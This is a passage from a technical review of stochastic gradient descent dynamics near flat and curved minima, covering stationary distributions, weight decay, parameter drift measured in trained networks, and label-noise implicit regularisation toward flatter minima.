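| Flatness exponent m | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Parameters spread further in a flatter minimum, and lowering the learning rate reduces that spread less. In the limit of large m, the loss becomes a flat floor between two walls, and the spread no longer depends on η. The absolute-error example with contradictory labels behaves this way.

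Convergence also slows down as η shrinks. At m = 4, reducing η by a factor of 10 reduces the guaranteed rate by a factor of 1,000, but this is only a bound, and the real slowdown is probably smaller. A random walk needs a number of steps proportional to the squared distance it must cover, divided by η²c. By this estimate, convergence takes only about 32 times as long.

Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee checked the spread on the problem of estimating a median when few data points lie near it. For m = 4, the exact stationary distribution approached the predicted density, which is proportional to exp(−2z⁴) in rescaled units. They also allow correlation between consecutive data points, and in their example a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective noise variance by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Positive correlations increase the spread, and the negative correlations that shuffling creates reduce it.

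If the loss is a sum of separate functions of each parameter with different exponents m, each parameter spreads on its own scale, η^(1/m). As η shrinks, the flattest parameters account for nearly all of the remaining distance from the minimum. The theorem requires a finite m in every direction, so it excludes exactly flat directions and losses such as exp(−1/x²), which rise more slowly near the minimum than any power.

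### Bounded floors and weight decay

SGD has a stationary distribution on a flat region with ends, because the walls keep the random walk inside, and on one that closes on itself, such as a circle. The flat regions of overparameterised networks are generally of neither kind. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I*, proves that the set of exact solutions is unbounded for almost every choice of targets if the network is smooth, its outputs change at a bounded rate with the parameters, and it could also fit one more example with any target. The extra target can be arbitrarily large, and because the outputs change at a bounded rate, fitting it can require arbitrarily distant parameters. These parameters still fit the original examples, so they lie in the flat region.

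Weight decay, a small penalty ½μ‖θ‖² on the size of the parameters, adds μ to every curvature, so it pulls the parameters back even on an unbounded floor. The variance along an exactly flat direction then levels off at about ηc/(2μ). With η = 0.1, μ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and c = 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, this is 0.031, or a root-mean-square distance of 0.18, and the variance has a relaxation time of 10,000 steps. The average displacement takes twice as long to decay, so a run that starts one unit from the centre is still 0.37 away on average after 20,000 steps. Shuffling the data each epoch reduces the root-mean-square distance to about 0.03 with 1,562 batches per epoch, but the average displacement decays at the same rate.

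With curvature noise, weight decay also thins the tails. The small-step calculation that gave the Cauchy distribution now gives a tail exponent of about 1 + 2μ/(ηΓ). The variance is finite only if this exponent exceeds 2, so μ must be greater than ηΓ/2. For Γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the weight decay in this example would be right at the limit.

The penalty also shifts the minimum. On the curve ab = 1, the sum a² + b² is smallest at a = b = 1, so weight decay pulls the parameters toward that point, or toward a = b = −1 on the other branch. The new minimum is at ab = 1 − μ, where the model no longer fits its example exactly, so weight decay creates some gradient noise at a minimum that used to interpolate. The remaining errors are of order μ, so the noise variance is at most of order μ², and the resulting plateau is only of order ημ.

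The Bayesian setting of Mandt and colleagues can include such a restoring force because their loss contains the log of the prior, divided by the number of examples. For 50,000 examples, a Gaussian prior with unit variance adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ to every curvature. At η = 0.1, the relaxation time along a flat direction is then 250,000 steps.

### Directions that are not yet stationary

Even when SGD has a stationary distribution, it may describe a trained network poorly, because training can end long before SGD gets close to it. In the earlier worked example, the direction with a curvature of 10⁻⁶ has a stationary distribution, but its second moment would take about 11.5 million steps to get 90% of the way to its plateau. With B = 32 and a dataset of 50,000 examples, that is more than 7,000 passes through the data.

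Until then, the distribution along this direction depends on the starting point and the number of steps, as it does along a direction with no curvature. Eventually the distribution along the nearly flat direction stops depending on the starting point, whereas along an exactly flat direction with slope noise it keeps spreading.

### Noise that vanishes with the loss

In networks that can fit every example, the noise fades as the loss falls to zero. Wojtowytsch studies noise whose variance is at most proportional to the loss. If the squared gradient is also at least a constant times the loss, SGD with a small enough constant learning rate converges to a minimiser exponentially fast. With noise of constant strength, the expected loss would stop falling at a level proportional to the learning rate.

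Different runs then stop at different points of the floor, and the distribution of end points depends on the initialisation. Under strong conditions on the noise, Wojtowytsch also proves convergence to a global minimum from any starting point for some losses that have local minima. The proof relies on occasional long jumps into the low-loss region, which Wojtowytsch does not expect to see on realistic time scales.

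The continuous-time companion paper, *Part II*, asks whether such noise can also support a distribution that is spread around the floor. It assumes noise of equal strength in all directions with a variance exactly proportional to the loss. Write s for the noise strength, which is proportional to η. The random spreading and the downhill pull then balance if

s∇(Lρ) + ρ∇L = 0,

where ρ is the density of the parameters. The solution is proportional to L^(−1−1/s), which is infinite on the floor.

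Whether it can be normalised depends on the number k of curved directions. At a small distance r from the floor, L grows as r² and the volume as r^(k−1), so the integral is finite near the floor only if k > 2 + 2/s. This requires more than two curved directions and s > 2/(k − 2). Below that threshold the noise is too weak to keep the parameters off the floor, and every stationary distribution lies entirely on it. Above the threshold the spread-out distribution exists alongside those on the floor, because a run that starts on the floor never leaves it. In many cases it is not known whether runs from ordinary starting points approach the spread-out distribution. *Part II* proves that the stationary distribution is unique for losses that stay above zero everywhere. Its convergence proof also covers some losses that vanish at a finite number of points, but not losses that vanish along a valley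 floor.

The integral must also be finite far from the floor. This is impossible if the loss grows quadratically, and faster growth conflicts with the bounded curvature that analyses of discrete SGD usually assume. The main theorems require the floor to be bounded, which *Part II* calls unrealistic for deep learning. They also require noise in every direction, but real minibatch noise has low rank.

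SGD can still have a stationary distribution when the floor is unbounded. In one of the paper's examples, the loss is zero along an entire line and its walls get steeper with distance from the origin. If the noise is strong enough, the spread-out density falls fast enough along the line to be normalised.

As s decreases to the threshold on a bounded floor, the distribution collapses onto the floor and favours the points where the walls are least steep. With noise of constant strength, the Boltzmann distribution also does this as the temperature falls to zero, but it measures steepness differently. For two curved directions with curvatures λ₁ and λ₂, it weights each point by 1/√(λ₁λ₂). The corresponding weight for vanishing noise is the inverse of the arithmetic–geometric mean of λ₁ and λ₂, a value between their ordinary average and √(λ₁λ₂). A point with curvatures 1 and 0.01 is therefore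 10 times as likely as one with curvatures 1 and 1 under constant noise, but only 3.8 times as likely under vanishing noise. (The two-direction case is an illustration, since its threshold lies at infinite noise strength.)

### The long-run distribution over many minima

The results so far concern a single minimum or a single connected set of minima. In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) study how often SGD visits each minimum and saddle point of a loss that has many separate ones. They group the points of zero gradient into connected components, so a whole manifold of minima counts as one component.

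For small η, every stationary distribution gives each component a probability roughly proportional to exp(−E/η), where E is the component's energy. SGD moves from one component to another with probability roughly exp(−B/η), where B is the barrier for that move. A component's energy is the smallest total barrier of any set of moves that leads to it from every other component. A component that is not a local minimum always has exponentially less probability than some component that is. Because the energy depends on the noise as well as the loss, the component with the lowest energy need not have the lowest loss.

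If the noise is Gaussian with variance c in every direction, E is 2L/c, which again gives the Boltzmann distribution. With η = 0.1 and c = 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, a minimum with loss lower by 0.01 is about 10²⁸⁰ times as probable. Such ratios apply to a run long enough to cross every barrier many times, and the crossing times also grow exponentially.

Azizian and colleagues assume that the loss goes to infinity in every direction, which makes every valley floor bounded, and that the noise has positive variance in every direction at every point. Their example of a suitable loss satisfies the first assumption by including weight decay. The second fails for minibatch noise in overparameterised networks, because the gradients of n examples can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions, which leaves some directions without noise. The theorem also gives one probability to each component as a whole, so it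 doesn't determine how SGD is distributed along a valley floor.

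## How far trained networks drift after the loss has settled

Parameters keep moving long after a network's accuracy has stopped improving. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) measured this movement in five convolutional networks already trained to classify the more than one million labelled photographs in ImageNet. They resumed training for ten epochs, about 50,000 steps, at the small learning rates from the end of the original training (10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, with batches of 256 and momentum 0.9).

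The length of each step stayed nearly constant. The squared distance from the starting point kept growing in all five networks, roughly as t^ν after t steps. The exponent ν is 1 for an ordinary random walk and 2 for straight-line motion at constant speed. Physicists call the motion anomalous diffusion when ν differs from 1, or more specifically subdiffusion when ν is below 1 and superdiffusion when it is above 1.

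### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

Kunin and colleagues then varied one setting at a time in ResNet-18, one of the five networks, and trained for two epochs per run. They tried 20 learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, 20 batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 and 20 momentum values from 0.8 to 0.99. Their theory assumes a quadratic loss and a noise covariance C proportional to the Hessian, C = σ²H/B. The expected squared step length is then

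η²σ² tr(H) / [B(1 − β²)],

where tr(H) is the sum of all the curvatures. They estimated σ² tr(H) from a single run, and the formula then predicted the step length accurately for every other setting. This is good evidence that the total noise barely changes between settings. It is no evidence of a restoring force, because at small learning rates the step length would be almost the same without one.

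The exponent fell as the learning rate rose. Kunin and colleagues explain this by comparing each curved direction to a weight on a spring with friction. With momentum, a displaced parameter either returns gradually to the minimum or overshoots and oscillates. By their formula, it oscillates if the curvature exceeds (1 − β)²/[2η(1 + β)], which is about 26 at η = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.9, and 2.6 at η = 10⁻³. Oscillating parameters undo their earlier steps, so the distance grows more slowly at a larger learning rate because more directions oscillate. Higher momentum has the same effect. The batch size isn't in the formula, but changing it in the experiments also changed the exponent, though not in a consistent direction.

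The exponent describes only how the distance traveled grows over time. The squared distance also contains a factor η², where η is the learning rate, so a network trained with a larger learning rate can travel farther in a run of a given length even if its exponent is lower. This qualifies the conclusion of Kunin and colleagues that a larger learning rate slows movement through parameter space.

The spring picture has more trouble explaining exponents above 1. Kunin and colleagues attribute superdiffusion to directions in which the weights return slowly, so that successive steps stay positively correlated for a long time. But in their formula, those correlations turn negative within about a hundred steps at β = 0.9 for curvatures above 0.01. They must eventually turn negative, because a stationary process with finite variance cannot keep moving away from its starting point. Superdiffusion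 over thousands of steps therefore needs another explanation, and the obvious candidate is a steady drift.

If each step adds a drift of just 1% of its random length, the drift contributes as much squared distance as the random walk after 10,000 steps. The measured exponent would then rise from about 1.1 around 1,000 steps to 1.5 around 10,000. Kunin and colleagues found that the fitted exponent rose with the length of the path they fitted. A random walk plus a drift fits their suggestion that the squared distance is a sum of several power laws, of which the fastest-growing gradually dominates.

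### Fast at first, slow later

Chen, Qu and Gong (2021), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, tracked the parameters from the start of training. Their main example is ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10, trained with plain SGD at η = 0.1 and B = 1,024 for 500 epochs, or 24,000 steps. Within windows of 1,000 steps, they computed the average squared distance between the parameters at one step and those a given number of steps later.

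Early in training, the parameters were subdiffusive over short intervals and superdiffusive over longer ones. The superdiffusion gradually weakened, and after about 21,000 steps the motion followed a single power law with an exponent of 0.78 across all intervals. The subdiffusion was still present after 5,000 epochs. Deeper networks and networks without shortcut connections behaved similarly, and varying the batch size from 128 to 1,024 changed the early exponent by at most about 15%.

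Chen and colleagues attribute the superdiffusion to a rough, fractal-like loss landscape, in which occasional large gradients cause long jumps. Some of the superdiffusion early in training probably comes from steady descent instead, because the network still has far to go downhill. In their learning-rate experiments, the exponent over the first 5,000 steps at η = 0.001 was 2, which is what steady descent in one direction produces without any jumps.

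The late exponent may also reflect both random motion and drift. With 48 batches per epoch, a lag of 1,000 steps spans about 20 epochs. If the data were reshuffled each epoch, as is usual, the random displacement along flat directions would stop growing after one epoch, and most of the later growth would have to come from drift.

### Power laws without flat directions

An exponent below 1 does not require exactly flat directions, or even an unusual kind of noise. Consider a direction with curvature λ that has already reached its plateau variance S∞. With independent minibatches and no momentum, the expected squared displacement after t more steps is

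2S∞[1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ].

Along a direction with curvature λ, the mean squared displacement at first grows linearly, like a random walk, by η²c per step, where η is the learning rate and c is the variance of the gradient noise. After about 1/(ηλ) steps it levels off at 2S∞, twice the stationary variance of the weights in that direction. A network has many directions with very different curvatures, so the displacement levels off in some while it is still growing linearly in others, and the sum can look like a power law over many steps.

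For example, take 100 directions with curvature 1, 1,000 with curvature 10⁻², 10,000 with 10⁻⁴ and 100,000 with 10⁻⁶. Let the noise be proportional to curvature, so that the squared distance has the same plateau in every direction. At η = 0.1, the first group has levelled off after 1,000 steps and the second is 63% of the way to its plateau. After 100,000 steps, the second group has levelled off and the third is 63% of the way. The total squared distance grows tenfold while the number of steps grows a hundredfold, which gives an exponent of ½. Every direction has a restoring force and a finite plateau, so the growth would eventually stop.

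If the number of directions with curvature above λ grows as λ^(−s) when λ falls, with s between 0 and 1, the squared distance grows as t^s. If every tenfold range of curvature contains the same number of directions, the squared distance grows only as the logarithm of t. *Train longer, generalize better* also reported logarithmically slow movement away from the initial weights, but at the beginning of training, before the network is near any minimum, so levelling off around a minimum cannot explain that result.

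The noise matters as much as the curvatures. If the noise in the example were equal in every direction, the 100,000 flattest directions would contribute most of the distance, and the exponent would be close to 1 over the same interval. We can therefore infer little about either the noise or the curvatures from the exponent of the total distance unless we have measured the other.

### Larger variance in sharper directions

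Measuring the variance of the weights along separate directions can distinguish these cases. In thermal equilibrium, where the noise is equally strong in every direction, the variance along a direction is inversely proportional to its curvature λ. If the noise is instead proportional to curvature, the variance is the same in all directions. Kunin and colleagues found support for equal variance when they projected five epochs of ResNet-18's path onto the steepest and thirtieth-steepest Hessian eigenvectors. The path spread about equally far along both, although their curvatures differed about sixfold.

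Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found a third pattern, in which the variance is larger in sharper directions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST (η = 0.1, B = 50) and recorded the 2,500 weights between those layers for ten epochs, or 12,000 steps, late in training. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the recorded weights vary most.

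The first principal component was a drift that persisted for much longer than an epoch. Moving the weights along it widened the gap between the network's output for the correct class and its other outputs, which lowers the cross-entropy loss slightly without reaching a minimum. The weights moved randomly in the other components, and the first 35 components contained about 90% of the remaining variance.

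Feng and Tu measured the flatness F along each component as the width of the interval in which the loss stays below e ≈ 2.72 times its value at the solution. The variance fell roughly as F⁻⁴ for several batch sizes and learning rates. The curvature λ is proportional to 1/F², so the variance grew roughly as λ², whereas at thermal equilibrium it would fall as 1/λ.

Feng and Tu start their explanation from the losses on individual minibatches. Each minibatch pulls the weights toward its own minimum like a spring, and the springs are stiffer in steeper directions, so the random pushes are stronger there. The average restoring force is weak because the loss is already small, and the weights have not had time to relax. The variance therefore depends only on the strength of the pushes, which gives F⁻². Feng and Tu attribute the difference from F⁻⁴ to the approximations in their theory.

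The second-moment recursion gives the same result. Before a direction has relaxed, its variance is proportional to the noise variance c, not to c/λ. If c is proportional to λ, the variance falls as F⁻². To get F⁻⁴, c would have to grow as λ², an exponent at the upper end of the range that Zhang and colleagues derived for the power law between noise and curvature. Much of the contrast with thermal equilibrium therefore comes from comparing directions that have not reached equilibrium with an equilibrium law.

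SGD spreads parameters most in the sharp directions of the loss, whereas statistical physics predicts the widest spread in the flat ones. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that this anomaly disappears if one distinguishes the loss from an effective energy, which also accounts for noise that differs between directions. This removes the conflict, but partly by definition, because the effective energy is flat wherever the parameters spread widely. It doesn't explain why they spread most in the sharp directions of the loss.

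### The dispute over principal components

Kühn and Rosenow object to Feng and Tu's use of principal components, because these are computed from the path itself, and a path of finite length varies more in some directions than in others by chance. They simulated SGD with equal curvature and equal noise in every direction, for 12,000 steps in 2,500 dimensions, the same numbers as in Feng and Tu's experiment. The variance was equal in every direction in the original coordinates, but along the principal components both the variance and the correlation time appeared to differ strongly.

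Chance alone can also make the variances of the principal components fall steeply. In a random walk in many dimensions with equal noise in each, the variance of the i-th component falls roughly as 1/i². Feng and Tu's variances fell as i^(−2.6) between the 20th and the 200th component, which is steeper but not by much.

This artefact spreads the variances out, but it cannot by itself make the high-variance directions sharp, because all directions in the simulation are equally sharp. Kühn and Rosenow therefore also compared the two methods on real weights, using the 450 in the first layer of a LeNet trained without weight decay. The variance grew as λ^1.54 (about F⁻³) along the principal components and as λ^1.02 (about F⁻²) along the Hessian eigenvectors. Using principal components inflated the exponent, but sharper directions had larger variance with either method.

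So Feng and Tu appear to be right about the sign of the relation between variance and curvature but to have overestimated its strength. Kühn and Rosenow attribute the sign to the anti-correlation that shuffling creates. Every curvature in that layer lay far below the crossover, where shuffling leaves the variance roughly proportional to the curvature. For the steepest directions of the whole LeNet, which lie above the crossover, they found equal variance, as Kunin and colleagues had in ResNet-18.

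The inverse relation between weight variance and flatness can also arise without shuffling. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* derives it for a two-layer linear network with fewer parameters than examples, noisy labels and independent minibatches. With one layer, the weights can fluctuate more in some directions than in others, but the loss is equally steep along all of them, so variance and flatness are unrelated. With two layers, the steepness of the loss in one layer's weights depends on the other layer's weights. This coupling also leaves some directions within a layer without noise or restoring force, so the weights fluctuate only in the remaining directions. The paper finds that the loss is steeper along the modes that fluctuate more.

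The derivation applies to synthetic Gaussian data and a continuous-time approximation of SGD. It shows that layered structure is enough to produce the relation, but not how much layers, shuffling and unrelaxed directions each contribute to it in Feng and Tu's network.

### What a finite window can show

All of these studies followed single runs for a limited time and used variation over time as a substitute for variation across many runs. The length of the window limits which directions can reach their plateau. A direction settles within a window of T steps only if its relaxation time is shorter than T, which requires a curvature above (1 − β)/(2ηT) if minibatches are independent. The last column of the table gives this limit:

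| Study | Network | Window (steps) | What the study followed | Curvature needed to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunin and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 50,000 | total distance | 0.01 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-14 | 1,000 | total distance | 0.005 |
| Feng and Tu | two hidden layers, MNIST | 12,000 | 2,500 weights of one layer | 0.0004 |
| Kühn and Rosenow | LeNet | 20,000 | 5,000 of 137,000 directions, mean drift removed | 0.004 |

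Below these curvatures, nearly flat and exactly flat directions look the same. Total distance also adds up all directions, so a few that drift can hide many that have settled. Measurements along eigenvectors avoid this but take a lot of computation for thousands of directions, so they start with the steepest.

Subtracting the average velocity to remove the mean drift, as Kühn and Rosenow did, also removes part of any real random walk, because a random walk generally ends some distance from where it began. Principal component analysis doesn't need this step because the first component captures most of the drift, but it introduces the artefacts described above.

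The directions left out of the variance measurements can still affect what a network does. When Kühn and Rosenow deleted the component of LeNet's weights along the 5,000 steepest eigenvectors, test accuracy dropped from 63% to 44%. Deleting the component along about 2,000 more, all flatter than any direction in the variance measurements, reduced accuracy to 10%, or chance level. These deletions move the weights much farther than a trained network drifts, so they show that position along such directions can matter but not that ordinary drift does harm.

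### Language models and other large networks

Hardly anyone has measured flat directions in language models. In their NanoGPT experiment, Ignashin and colleagues covered only the 20 steepest directions they could find. Studies of larger models have tracked how far the weights move but have not computed the Hessian, so they do not show how much of the movement was along flat or steep directions.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared movement in the weights with movement in the outputs of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and recorded the log-probability that each checkpoint assigned to each of 10,000 texts. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, squared distance grew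 roughly as a power of the number of steps. The exponent was 0.83 to 1.1 for the weights, close to the value of 1 for a random walk, but only 0.15 to 0.33 for the outputs. With typical exponents of 0.9 and 0.2, ten times as many steps would multiply the squared distance by about 8 in the weights and 1.6 in the outputs.

This would be expected if much of the movement were along directions that barely affect the predictions. Kishino and colleagues attribute it to flat directions arising from permutation symmetry, meaning that exchanging two hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged. But exchanging units is a jump between distant points in parameter space. Continuous symmetries, such as rescaling a ReLU unit's weights, are a more direct source of flat directions. Nearly flat directions would also explain the result, since the weights settle quickly along steep directions, which keeps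 the outputs stable. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so each exponent is estimated from about ten points.

The learning-rate schedule can strongly affect how far the weights drift. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) measured the distance between a diffusion model's weights 1,000 steps apart, around step 400,000. The distance averaged 68 at a constant learning rate and 0.85, about 80 times smaller, with a 40,000-step cosine decay. Many large models finish training with such a decay, so their drift at the end of training may be much smaller than measurements at a constant learning rate suggest.

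The most detailed record so far is *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), which covers two trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate for OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model that writes code. The model's loss on tokens determined by Python's grammar reached its floor within the first 4% of training, but the neurons responsible kept changing. For each of 169 pieces of Python grammar, Wilam tracked the 5% of neurons that responded to it most, and none of these sets had settled by the last checkpoint. Of the neurons that left a set, 57% later returned, against 17% of comparable neurons.

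Wilam also measured how far the weights of one middle layer moved. Adam-family optimisers rescale gradients so that each step changes a parameter by about η, whatever the size of its gradient. A free random walk would therefore cover about η√t per parameter in t steps. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights covered 0.65 of this distance early in training and 0.30 late in training. Wilam inferred the step length from the learning rate rather than recording it, but the decline suggests that the steps increasingly cancel.

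Free diffusion along flat directions fits this record poorly, since it should proceed at a steady pace when the learning rate is constant. Wilam favors the explanation that noise moves the weights among many ways of computing the same thing, within a region that shrinks as training continues. The training loss was also still falling, so the weights were not moving around a settled minimum. Without curvature measurements, it is unknown whether weak restoring forces, the cancellation from shuffling or continued learning confined the weights' movement.

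## How noise in steep directions pushes SGD along a curved valley

Some of the measured paths combine random motion with a slow, steady drift. Noise can cause drift along an exactly flat direction even if none of the noise acts in that direction. The noise moves the parameters back and forth across the valley, and if the steepness of the walls changes along the valley, these movements add up to a push along the floor.

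### A valley with uneven walls

Take the loss ½h(x)y², where h(x) > 0 is the curvature across the valley at position x. Every point on the line y = 0 is a minimum, as in the straight valley, but the steepness of the walls now depends on x. With h′ for the slope of h, the gradient is

h(x)y in the y direction and ½h′(x)y² in the x direction.

Both components of the gradient are zero on the floor. On either side of it, y² is positive, so gradient descent moves x toward smaller h. Displacements to the left and right cancel in y, but their effects on x add up.

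Suppose that the gradient noise acts only in the y direction, with variance c. After a few relaxation times, y² averages about ηc/(2h), the plateau variance. Each step changes x by −η × ½h′y², so the average change per step is

−η²c h′/(4h).

This push is proportional to η², so it is tiny in any single step. But no restoring force acts on x, so the push accumulates, and over about 1/η² steps x moves a distance that does not shrink with the learning rate. Mulayoff and Michaeli's theorem leaves out this push because it assumes a quadratic loss, for which h′, a third derivative of the loss, is zero.

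Label noise fixes the size of c. Let the model's prediction be √h(x) × y and its target 0, and add a fresh random error of variance σ² to the target at every step. The squared-error loss is then ½h(x)y², and with batches of one the noise variance along y is c = σ²h. The displacement y² averages ησ²/2 at every x, and the drift becomes

−η²σ²h′/4 per step.

So x follows gradient descent on the curvature h, with an effective learning rate of η²σ²/4. Larger batches divide this by B.

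For h(x) = 1 + x², η = 0.1 and label errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of y settles within about 5 steps. With a batch size of 1, x shrinks toward 0, the flattest point of the floor, by a factor of e every 20,000 steps. With B = 32, this takes 640,000 steps, so x moves from 1 to 0.86 in 100,000 steps. The noise variance at x = 0 is 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ at this batch size, the same as in the earlier worked example, where noise acting along the floor spread the parameters by 0.56, also in 100,000 steps.

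Without label noise, the drift stops when the model fits every example, because c is then zero. Shuffling the data each epoch does not remove the drift. Label errors redrawn at every step are independent regardless of the order of the examples. If the errors are fixed and the model cannot fit them, shuffling still leaves the variance unchanged in directions whose curvature is above the crossover.

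### From one valley to neural networks

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) began the study of this push in neural networks with *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process is a random motion with a restoring force proportional to the displacement, and the parameters move across the valley in this way. They train networks with squared error, add fresh random noise to the labels at every step, and consider parameter values that fit the noiseless training data exactly.

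At such a point, label noise gives every curved direction the same plateau variance, ησ²/(2B), as in the deep linear networks above. Each direction then pushes the parameters toward places where its own curvature is lower, and all of them push with equal weight. The total drift per step is

−(η²σ²/4B) ∇ tr H, taken along the floor,

where tr H is the sum of all the curvatures, a common measure of the sharpness of a minimum. At these points, tr H equals the average squared length of the prediction gradient ∇f over the training examples. The drift therefore leads to parameters where small changes alter the predictions less.

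Blanc and colleagues proved that SGD leaves any such point if tr H has a slope along the floor there. After about η^(−1.6) steps, the parameters have moved a distance of at least order η^0.4, and tr H has fallen by a similar amount. For η = 10⁻⁴, ignoring constants, that is a distance of about 0.025 after about 2.5 million steps. The result is therefore local, and a movement this small hardly changes what a network computes.

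In their experiments, SGD moved much further along the valley floor. In one, it had to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. Without label noise, it fitted the measurements, but its error on new measurements stayed high. Adding label noise brought this error to zero too, in a time that grew as 1/η². In another experiment, they fitted two-layer ReLU networks to 12 points in the plane. Without label noise, the fitted curves varied with the initialisation and were often complicated. With it, the networks settled on simple curves that joined the points by nearly straight lines.

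The effect disappeared when SGD trained only one layer. The predictions are then linear in the trained weights, except where a ReLU unit switches on or off, so the walls are equally steep along most of the floor and nothing pushes the parameters along it.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the local result to long runs. They show that over a short stretch of training, the parameters stay close to the path of gradient descent on a modified loss, L + (ησ²/B)R, plus a random fluctuation with mean zero. For small η, R is ¼ tr H. By joining many such stretches, they prove that SGD comes close to a point where the modified loss has almost no slope. This point need not be the flattest on the valley floor, since it can be a local minimum or a saddle of tr H.

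They tested this by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 256, flipping labels at random with probability 0.2. They started from two networks that classified every training image correctly but generalised poorly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other had first memorised random labels and then learned the true ones, and had a test accuracy of 48%.

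SGD with label noise lowered tr H from both starting points. It reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD started from random weights when it began at the first point, and came within 1% of that accuracy when it began at the second. Larger learning rates strengthened the effect, and adding momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the penalty by 1/(1 − β) = 10, improved the results further. Test accuracy rose as tr H fell, which fits the theory but does not establish that the lower curvature caused the better accuracy.

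### Larger learning rates

For larger η, the plateau variance rises and so does the push. In Damian and colleagues' full formula, each curvature λ contributes

−(1/2η) log(1 − ηλ/2) = λ/4 + ηλ²/16 + η²λ³/48 + …

to R. The slope of this expression is 1/(1 − ηλ/2) times its small-step value of ¼, the same factor by which a finite learning rate raises the plateau. High curvatures therefore count for more than low ones, and as the largest curvature approaches the stability limit 2/η, it dominates the penalty.

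Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works this out exactly for the earlier model with weights a and b and output ab. The target is 1 plus a fresh Gaussian error of variance σ² at every step. With ρ for the prediction minus the noisy target, one step changes the weights to a − ηbρ and b − ηaρ. Squaring and subtracting gives

(a² − b²) at the next step = (1 − η²ρ²)(a² − b²).

This identity holds at any learning rate. Without label noise, ρ goes to zero at learning rates below the stability limit, and the imbalance a² − b² stops changing. With label noise, ρ keeps fluctuating, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. The curvature across the valley floor is √((a² − b²)² + 4), which is smallest at a = b = 1, so SGD drifts toward that point. In a run that starts at a = 2, b = ½, the curvature falls from 4.25 to 2.43 by the time the imbalance has shrunk to 37% of its initial value.

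For small η, ρ² averages σ², and the imbalance shrinks by a fraction η²σ² per step, in agreement with the drift formula. At larger η, recent label errors still displace the prediction, and near a = b = 1 the average of ρ² rises to σ²/(1 − η). Hofmann's rate is therefore

η²σ²/(1 − η).

The curvature there is 2, so the extra factor is the same as in Damian and colleagues' formula. At η = 1, the balanced point reaches its stability limit and the expression diverges. A separate calculation for this case gives a finite rate of about 0.68σ. For label errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the number of steps that shrink the imbalance to 37% is:

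| Learning rate η | Small-step formula | Finite-step result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 0.5 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 12,300 | 1,230 |
| 1.0 | 10,000 | 150 |

Hofmann's simulations closely matched the finite-step rates below the stability limit. At the limit, the measured rate was within 1% of the prediction for label errors of 0.01 and 35% above it for errors of 0.08. The small-step theory can thus severely underestimate the drift when the learning rate is close to the limit, where full-batch training often ends up.

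### Any noise, any smooth valley

Label noise is a special case because its covariance at a minimiser is proportional to the Hessian. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, allow any noise covariance. They prove that as η goes to zero, the position of SGD after T/η² steps converges in distribution to the position at time T of a random process on the manifold of minimisers.

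The proof follows a different quantity from the parameters themselves. For each parameter vector θ, let Φ(θ) be the point on the floor where gradient descent with infinitely small steps would end. The restoring force leaves Φ unchanged, because it only moves θ along the path that leads to the same end point. Following Φ therefore removes the fast motion across the valley and keeps the slow motion along the floor, which comes entirely from the noise. The process has four terms:

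- **Tangent noise.** Noise along the floor acts at full strength. On a straight floor with no other noise, this is the only term, and it gives the random walk with second moment η²ct after t steps.
- **Tangent noise compensation.** A step along the tangent of a curved floor leaves the floor, and the loss pulls the parameters back. On a circular floor of radius R, with noise of variance c along it, the average pull is c/(2R) toward the centre. This term depends on the shape of the floor and not on how steep the walls are.
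- **Normal regularisation.** Noise across the valley pushes the parameters along the floor, as in the valley with uneven walls. There the term is −c h′/(4h) per unit of time.
- **Mixed regularisation.** This term arises if the noise along the floor is correlated with the noise across it and the floor bends. On a circular floor, a clockwise push combined with an outward one turns the parameters through a smaller angle than an anticlockwise push combined with an inward one. If the noise pairs them in this way, the parameters drift anticlockwise.

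If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the parameters diffuse along the floor and drift toward places where the product of the non-zero curvatures is small. In the uneven valley, diffusion and drift balance when the density of x is proportional to 1/√h, as in the Boltzmann distribution. Label noise has no component along the floor, so only the normal regularisation remains, and in the limit the parameters follow a smooth, deterministic path that descends tr H along the floor.

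The theorem assumes that the loss is three times differentiable and that its minimisers form a smooth surface. The Hessian must have the same rank everywhere on this surface, and the loss must have positive curvature in every direction that leaves it. This excludes losses like x⁴, whose curvature is zero at the minimum. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps must also lead from any nearby point to the surface, and the limiting process must stay in the region where these conditions hold.

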